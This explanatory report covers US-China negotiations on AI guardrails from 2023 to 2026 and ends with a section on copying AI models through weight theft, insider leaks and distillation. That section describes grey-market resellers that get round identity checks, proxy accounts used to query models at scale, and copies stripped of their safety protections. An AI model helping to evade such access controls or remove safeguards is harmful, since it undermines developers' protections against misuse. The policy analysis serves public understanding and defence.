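# Great-power talks on AI guardrails and how national security shapes them

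## What is being negotiated, and the talks before 2026

Great-power talks on AI guardrails are negotiations between governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, over limits and safeguards on advanced artificial intelligence. A guardrail here is any agreed limit, legally binding or not, on how developers build or release AI or on how people and states use it. The same governments count on AI for military and economic strength, and their officials are wary of giving a rival an advantage in the talks. The two countries held their first formal meeting on the subject in May 2024, let the talks lapse, and resumed them in 2026.

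### Frontier models and their weights

The talks mostly concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, defines the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A rule for frontier models therefore applies to different models from one year to the next.

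Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, but the finished weights are computer files that people can copy and move like any others.

Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot take them back.

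### What a guardrail can limit

Guardrails can apply at different stages in the life of a model:

- Development: governments could cap the computing power that goes into training, or stop training for a time. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.
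- Release: governments could have developers test a model before the public gets it. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies backed tests for dangerous capabilities both before and after release.
- Use: governments could leave the model alone and rule out certain things that people might do with it, such as cyberattacks on power grids. The American and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs here.

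Export controls, which are government limits on the chips, equipment and technology that companies may sell abroad, can also slow AI development. One state imposes them on another without its agreement, so they are not guardrails in the sense above. Chinese officials have raised the American chip controls, directly or indirectly, at every meeting described below.

### The security dilemma, and why security agencies take part

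A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to respond. Suppose one state trains an AI model to find software flaws so that it can fix them in its own banks and power stations. Its rival sees that the model could find the same flaws in the rival's systems, and cannot tell which use the first state intends. The rival secretly trains a comparable model. The first state finds out, takes the secrecy as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up its own work. Each state now has more to fear from the other, although neither planned an attack.

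*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer expected Chinese models to match them soon. According to a summary in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that each country's pursuit of safety through a technological lead may leave both less secure unless they adopt shared guardrails. She also warns that security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, a concern many Chinese experts and officials would share.

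AI has both civilian and military uses, so talks about its safety soon involve security agencies. Many of the dangers are themselves security matters. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) begins with a Bletchley roundtable on misuse of frontier models, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. A test of how well a model can break into a network also shows what the model's owner could do with it, so officials who want to compare test results have to consider what they would reveal.

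Security agencies also have a reason to want the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that dialogue lets Washington see where Chinese AI is heading and where it succeeds or fails. She also spoke of learning China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Those remarks would give Chinese officials who read them a reason to say less at the next meeting.

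### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, criticised the invitation. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that her successor, Rishi Sunak, replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended and, like the United States, endorsed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

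China's delegate, vice-minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, defended in the opening session the open release of AI models and the right of all nations to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about nations' rights as a reference to the American chip controls, which the Commerce Department had tightened two weeks earlier. The Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

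On the second day, a smaller group of countries backed testing for national security risks and spoke of working with governments "with aligned interests". China, which had endorsed a description of the danger, was not part of this first testing arrangement. Its science ministry said afterwards that Wu had attended that day's ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and, The Japan Times (2023) reported, would not say why.

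### Geneva, May 2024

Later that November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, the foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed the following April to hold a first formal meeting. The Japan Times (2024) reported that it took place in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side. It was the only such meeting before the talks lapsed.

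American officials had narrowed the agenda before the talks. In Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), they described an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced systems, with no agreement expected and no joint research. They also said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which ruled out bargaining over the chip controls. Washington wanted a line of communication about dangerous AI without giving up any of its lead.

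Beijing wanted to discuss American restrictions, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), records its "stern stance" on them. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that China also called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson said the American delegation had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not specify the misuse.

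Singer attributes the poor result to the Americans bringing technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who hoped to get export controls lifted. The two sides did come to discuss different things, but the lists of participants only partly match Singer's description. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America, but Beijing also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which also included people from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls.

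Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later gave a deeper reason than staffing. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The article also describes a Chinese delegation that treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned quickly to export controls. In the milder Chinese account of the meeting, both sides recognised risks as well as opportunities. But if Sullivan is right, the security dilemma applies to the guardrails themselves, because the country that is behind suspects the leading country of proposing limits to preserve its lead.

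### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States and China had never made the nuclear statement together before.

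The promise covers only the decision to use a weapon. It leaves open whether AI may help to detect an attack, analyse intelligence or suggest targets before a human decides. News reports have sometimes overstated it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers such a ban unrealistic and wants the two governments to work out detailed red lines instead.

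China seems to have needed persuading. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that Washington had pushed a reluctant Beijing towards the statement, and points to how late it appears in China's account of the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) puts the nuclear sentence near the end and omits the call for prudence in military AI. The ministry's fuller *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), released within hours, includes both points in nearly the American wording, so the placing may reflect what Beijing wished to stress more than what it had accepted.

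Even so, this was a much easier promise to make than a limit on development, because neither country had to give up anything it was planning to do. When asked how pressing the danger was, Sullivan said that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Both governments also feared a nuclear war started by a computer. Officials on each side had stressed at Geneva that they wanted to prevent one, and a country does not gain from keeping that risk in its own arsenal.

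The statement also included no verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. Each government only declared what it would do. A cap on training would be worth little without verification, since a country that cheated could pull ahead. Checking compliance would require learning how many chips the other side has and what it runs on them.

Proposals also differ in how they affect the balance of power. Keeping humans in control of launch decisions would leave each country's warheads, chips and models unchanged, but a pause in training would keep the weaker country behind. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, compares this with nuclear arms control, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. He expects Beijing to see a training pause as a covert way to contain its rise. Washington also guarded its own advantage. At the same Lima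 meeting, Xi objected to the US policy of tight controls on a narrow range of technology, known as "small yard, high fences", and Biden defended it.

A small survey by Kimmel suggests the same. Seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from AI safety work and track II dialogues (talks between experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments), rated twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. Kimmel drew the respondents largely from personal contacts, and the officials already knew that nuclear talks had produced something, so the result is little more than a record of experienced opinion.

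Observers disagree about how much the Geneva meeting achieved. AI Safety in China treats the nuclear statement as a product of the meeting, while Singer says the dialogue failed to deliver meaningful progress. Sullivan defended the statement as a basic principle to build on, and thought the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

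### The lapse of official talks

Building on the nuclear statement would have required another meeting. Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed in August 2024 to hold more AI talks, according to Trivium China's *Wang and Sullivan agree to more AI talks* (2024), but a second round never took place. In Lima, Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances about the statement or anything else. During the transition, he urged Trump's team to resume the dialogue.

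When Trump took office in January 2025, the official US-China record on AI consisted of one meeting and a few sentences from Lima, and the chip controls that China objected to were still in force. That April, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the outcomes of the talks modest and the nuclear statement the most significant of them. According to AI Safety in China, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks in the period up to May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September they added a channel for handling AI incidents. Unofficial contacts had continued while the official talks were stopped. Kimmel cites a count of twelve track II dialogues on AI between China and the West,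 though their participants could not commit a government to anything.

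## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their economic negotiators met in New York to prepare for the Washington summit. After that summit, in September, the two governments published texts with three matching sentences on AI, in which they set up a dialogue, gave a date for its next exchange and promised a channel for AI incidents. Officials have described other agreements, including one on military decisions, but the evidence for these is mostly one side's account.

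### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Accounts of what the two presidents settled about AI differ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and, AI Safety in China reported, counted them with trade and investment as the meeting's three most important achievements. The White House fact sheet issued after the trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market.

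The first Chinese readout, like the American one, gave little indication that the presidents had discussed AI. Neither explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Then on 19 May, in answer to a question at a daily briefing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

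The presidents probably agreed that their officials should talk and settled little else. Guo explicitly mentioned a dialogue and Bessent's remark suggested one, but neither gave a date or an agenda. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but named no specific danger for the talks to address. The White House may have had nothing firm enough to list.

A dialogue also suited Beijing's wider aims. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* argued that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade-war truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to talk about AI helped keep relations calm and required few concessions from China. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the summit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from DigiChina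 at Stanford University, judged the promise of the new channels uncertain. The Geneva talks had achieved little, which gave reason for caution.

### New York, September

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who were already negotiating over trade, were responsible for preparing for the next summit. Around the start of August they held a call to work towards economic results. On the call, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about new American restrictions, according to The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026).

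Bessent and He Lifeng met in person on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters, which the bank lent them because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, joined them. They met to prepare possible agreements on trade, AI and other issues for the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

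Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and as a move "from opaque to more transparency". The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported beforehand that the Americans also meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks.

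The Chinese negotiators did not answer the proposal in public. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had included AI. The official readout mentioned candid and constructive exchanges but not the American proposal. Bessent told reporters that the day had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese account, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), placed the AI exchange within "consultations on economic and trade issues". The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, place or format.

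### Washington, September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Xi told Trump that the two AI powers compete but have more to gain from cooperation, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. That reads as an indirect complaint about American restrictions. Xi also proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, work together against misuse and keep the technology under human control. In the same report, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that they should keep talking about it and cooperate more.

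*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, contrasted Xi's measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Around the time of the summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. China published its list on 26 September, on the website of the State Council, the country's cabinet, and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both lists, and the table below compares them line by line.

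| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| State of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
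| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

The passages are so similar that officials must have worked from a common draft, with each side inserting its own term. The remaining differences are small. "Established" describes something already set up, while the Chinese wording leaves that for later. "By November" allows for an earlier meeting, unlike "in November". Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, so both governments apparently counted an earlier one, most likely the talks in New York.

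The two governments use different names for the technology. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. He dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China still says AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but the US government now applies "super intelligence" to AI in general. The SI Dialogue therefore covers ordinary AI systems as well as any future superhuman ones. The difference in terms could cause confusion if officials ever define an "SI incident", because a reader who takes the phrase in the researchers' sense would expect far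 fewer warnings.

The episode also suggests that an announcement by one side may not be a reliable record of what both agreed. The White House reported that Xi had agreed to the new name, but China's list of the summit's results, published within a day, does not mention it. The two accounts differ on other subjects too. In the American account, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in 2027 and 2028, which the Chinese list leaves out. On Iran, the American text has the leaders agreeing that the country can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese text says Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

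AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between police cooperation against drugs and the lease of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. Under a separate closing paragraph, the two armed forces were to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Chinese text does not connect this memorandum with the AI incident channel, so it is unclear whether the governments should use the AI channel or the military one if a military AI system caused an accident.

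The AI passages also do not explain what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's New York proposal had set a threshold, the national security event, but the published wording omits it, along with the request that laboratories share threat information. Neither passage limits how either country may build, release or use AI, so there is nothing yet to verify.

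CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. That seems a fair judgement of the AI results. In May the two governments only intended to talk, but by the end of September both had published the name of their dialogue, the month of its next exchange and a promise of a line of contact.

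On 28 September, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Within a week of Xi's departure, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. His position is consistent with the September text, which commits him to exchanging views and setting up a channel, but not to shared safety rules.

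### Bessent's speech, 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the SI Dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the prepared text. Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

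Bessent then added two subjects that are not in the September texts. He said the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The first would extend the dialogue to the work of AI developers, and Bessent would return to the second in his claims after Shenzhen. He presented both as American expectations and did not say that China had agreed to them.

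Bessent was cautious in the speech about the relationship as a whole, saying that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries and that their interests would not always coincide. An American audience wary of concessions would have wanted to hear that. He also described a limited cooperation, in which both countries keep trying to win the AI race but talk to each other about accidents that might happen along the way.

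### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The two leaders were still warm in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport, where Xi greeted a foreign leader in person for the first time since taking power in 2012. In the opening remarks it reports, Trump talked about Iran, energy supplies and American farmers, and Xi about keeping relations stable.

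The American and Chinese accounts of what the presidents agreed about AI differ. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, which Thorbecke also reports, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Trump's phrase is hard to reconcile with the position he had taken seven weeks earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant little more than the dialogue and the incident channel, which he had already accepted, but it is impossible to tell without details. The Chinese phrase is easier to interpret because Xi had said much the same in Washington in September. It sets out a principle for all AI but does not commit China to a particular limit.

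### The claim about military decisions

Bessent gave the most specific account the day after the meeting. Back from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the interview at some length.

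Bessent described the scope of the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would forbid a drone from choosing and attacking a single vehicle by itself, but the others might well allow it if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since someone who merely approves a machine's recommendation is involved.

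The agreement Bessent described would cover far more everyday military activity than the 2024 nuclear statement, but unlike that statement, it has no agreed wording. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. The White House could have published it in its fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), which it issued on the same day as the interview.

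There are reasons to think something was said. Bessent had raised human judgment in his speech ten days before, and China's phrase about human control is compatible with his claim. Weaker versions of the promise would also be easy to make, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war. But a Chinese official could endorse human control of AI in general and still deny having promised anything about military operations. Given the experience with the name "super intelligence", Bessent's claim is best treated as an oral understanding that only one side has reported.

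Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That argument is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. He also said that the presidents had not discussed the spying allegations surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. China's foreign ministry has called those allegations groundless.

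### Why the Treasury leads

It is odd for a finance minister to announce an agreement about military AI. Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but two years later tariff negotiators had replaced them.

The change probably has more to do with convenience than with any theory of AI. Bessent and He Lifeng already worked together and were preparing the summits at which the presidents would have to approve any AI agreement. Trump's priorities with China were largely economic. Adding AI to an existing negotiation was quicker than starting a new one, and it brought in more senior people. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, far outranks the official who led China's delegation at Geneva.

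The main advantage of the trade talks is regular contact, because they give both governments reasons to keep meeting that have nothing to do with AI. The first dialogue had no such support when relations changed. The new Board of Trade, which is to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, held its first session by video on 13 November. Officials who speak every few weeks about soybeans and tariffs can raise an AI problem without arranging a special conference.

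But the connection also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments have extended it only to 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the people responsible for the SI Dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs. The two governments may also leave AI until later. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that to build trust, both sides might start with something easy.

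Beijing has its own reason to like the arrangement, because the restrictions it most wants to change are economic measures. Talks that cover both trade and AI give Chinese negotiators a natural place to raise them, even though Greer ruled them out in New York. But the Commerce Department runs those restrictions, not Bessent's Treasury. Bessent had voiced differences over them with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, but played these down after Shenzhen. The Treasury also does not command the armed forces or test AI models. It can arrange talks on any of these subjects, but other departments would have to carry out most of what came of them.

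### The November exchange and what has followed

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange by the end of November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the SI Dialogue. Prokerala, carrying an agency report, took the September wording to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's statement that the summit would "advance" the dialogue fits that reading. The presidents did discuss AI there, so the two governments can say they met the deadline. But an hour between heads of state, much of it on other subjects, would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists. The Reuters report of Bessent's interview does not mention an exchange of testing practices, the most technical item in his speech.

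As of early December, Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. They were due to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the truce there. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting from "a very realistic point of view".

The table below sorts the year's AI items by how firmly the public record supports them. It includes the military memorandum because the governments announced it alongside the AI channel.

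| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written and published | Both governments' September texts |
| A further exchange by or in November | Written and published | Both September texts; a separate session is unconfirmed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written and published | Both September texts, without a definition of an incident |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication, still to be concluded | Written and published | Chinese text in Xinhua; CBS News attributes the plan to both governments |
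| The name "super intelligence" | Stated by one side only | White House, September |
| Notification of incidents that amount to national security events | Stated by one side only | Bessent's proposal in New York, reported by Stanciuc |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Stated by one side only | Bessent's speech, reported by The Straits Times |
| "Joint guardrails" | Stated by one side only | Trump, after Shenzhen |
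| AI "always under human control" | Stated by one side only | China's account of Shenzhen |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Stated by one side only | Bessent's interview, reported by AsiaOne |
| Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Excluded | Greer in New York, reported by Stanciuc |

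## Espionage: stolen models and copied abilities

American officials went into the September talks with the complaint that Chinese companies copy American AI models. This complaint does not appear in the AI passages of the two published lists. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that intellectual property would be at the top of the agenda, together with the risks of frontier models.

Officials and journalists often use "theft" or "espionage" to describe several different ways of copying AI. A rival can steal a model's weights or the research behind it, or recruit people who work on it. It can also use distillation, training its own model on another model's answers, which requires only the service that ordinary customers use. News reports sometimes confuse these methods. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign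 entities "cracking into" American networks. The White House memo behind the article, as Asia Times quoted it, accused them of using proxy accounts and tricking models into exposing information.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and can remove its safeguards with further training, but still needs chips to run it. The thief also does not get the developer's later improvements and still has to learn how to build the next model.

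A large model's weights take up a lot of space. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A developer that limits how much data can leave its servers has some chance of noticing a transfer that size. If a thief gets the weights out and runs the model in secret, the developer may never learn of the theft.

The usual scale for judging defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The first should keep out amateurs, the third should withstand criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. The RAND team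 expected labs to need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. Only the top two levels matter much between great powers, because the suspected thief is a state.

In April and September 2026, the White House and US security agencies published accusations of distillation, not of stolen weights. The lack of theft accusations is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a company may not know about a theft and has reasons to keep quiet if it does.

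### Research secrets and insiders

Research secrets include training methods, software, chip designs and the results of failed experiments. They save a rival months of trial and error, and unlike stolen weights they remain useful for the next model. They are also much harder to guard, because a person can memorize an idea and leave with it. A rival that later uses the same method may have discovered it independently.

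Prosecutors have the strongest cases when someone has copied files. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said he had moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

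An insider can supply weights or secrets and explain how to use them. A lab's records may show that an employee opened files without a good reason, but a researcher who moves to a competitor with only their experience has usually broken no law. Labs that try to prevent insider leaks by distrusting everyone with ties to China would lose researchers they need.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a lab sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade attempts by the lab's model and use the grades in training. The lab never sees the stronger model's weights, but it saves much of the time and money that the original developer spent finding out how to get good answers.

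Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers, payment services and false identity documents. When those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the identity checks. Servers known as "transfer stations" then relay the questions and hide where they come from. Professors, students and programmers use the same market, where prices can be 70 to 90 per cent below the official one. Some operators also sell records of their customers' questions and Claude's answers to Chinese model makers, who can use them to distil Claude without opening an account.

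A developer can see the traffic used to copy its model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which looks innocent on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic used internet addresses and other technical records to link such accounts to particular labs and, in DeepSeek's case, to specific researchers. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because Anthropic holds the records.

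Google and OpenAI also said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were copying their models' abilities, but Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. After its February post, Anthropic sent a letter to US lawmakers in June, which Uren summarises, and published a long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September. A news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd gives the September figures for Alibaba.

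| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, from more than 25,000 accounts | Uren |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million between May and July, with a daily peak of nearly 3 million from more than 3,500 accounts | 93.5 The Lloyd |

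The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added. DeepSeek, probably the best known of these companies abroad, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the February total. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a lab gained, because a one-line reply counts the same as a long worked solution.

### The Kratsios memo and the September advisory

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to federal agency heads. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original",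 but wrote that they could appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International reported that he also warned that the copies' makers could strip out security protections.

The memo promised American companies more information and better coordination, and said the government would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no sanctions. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

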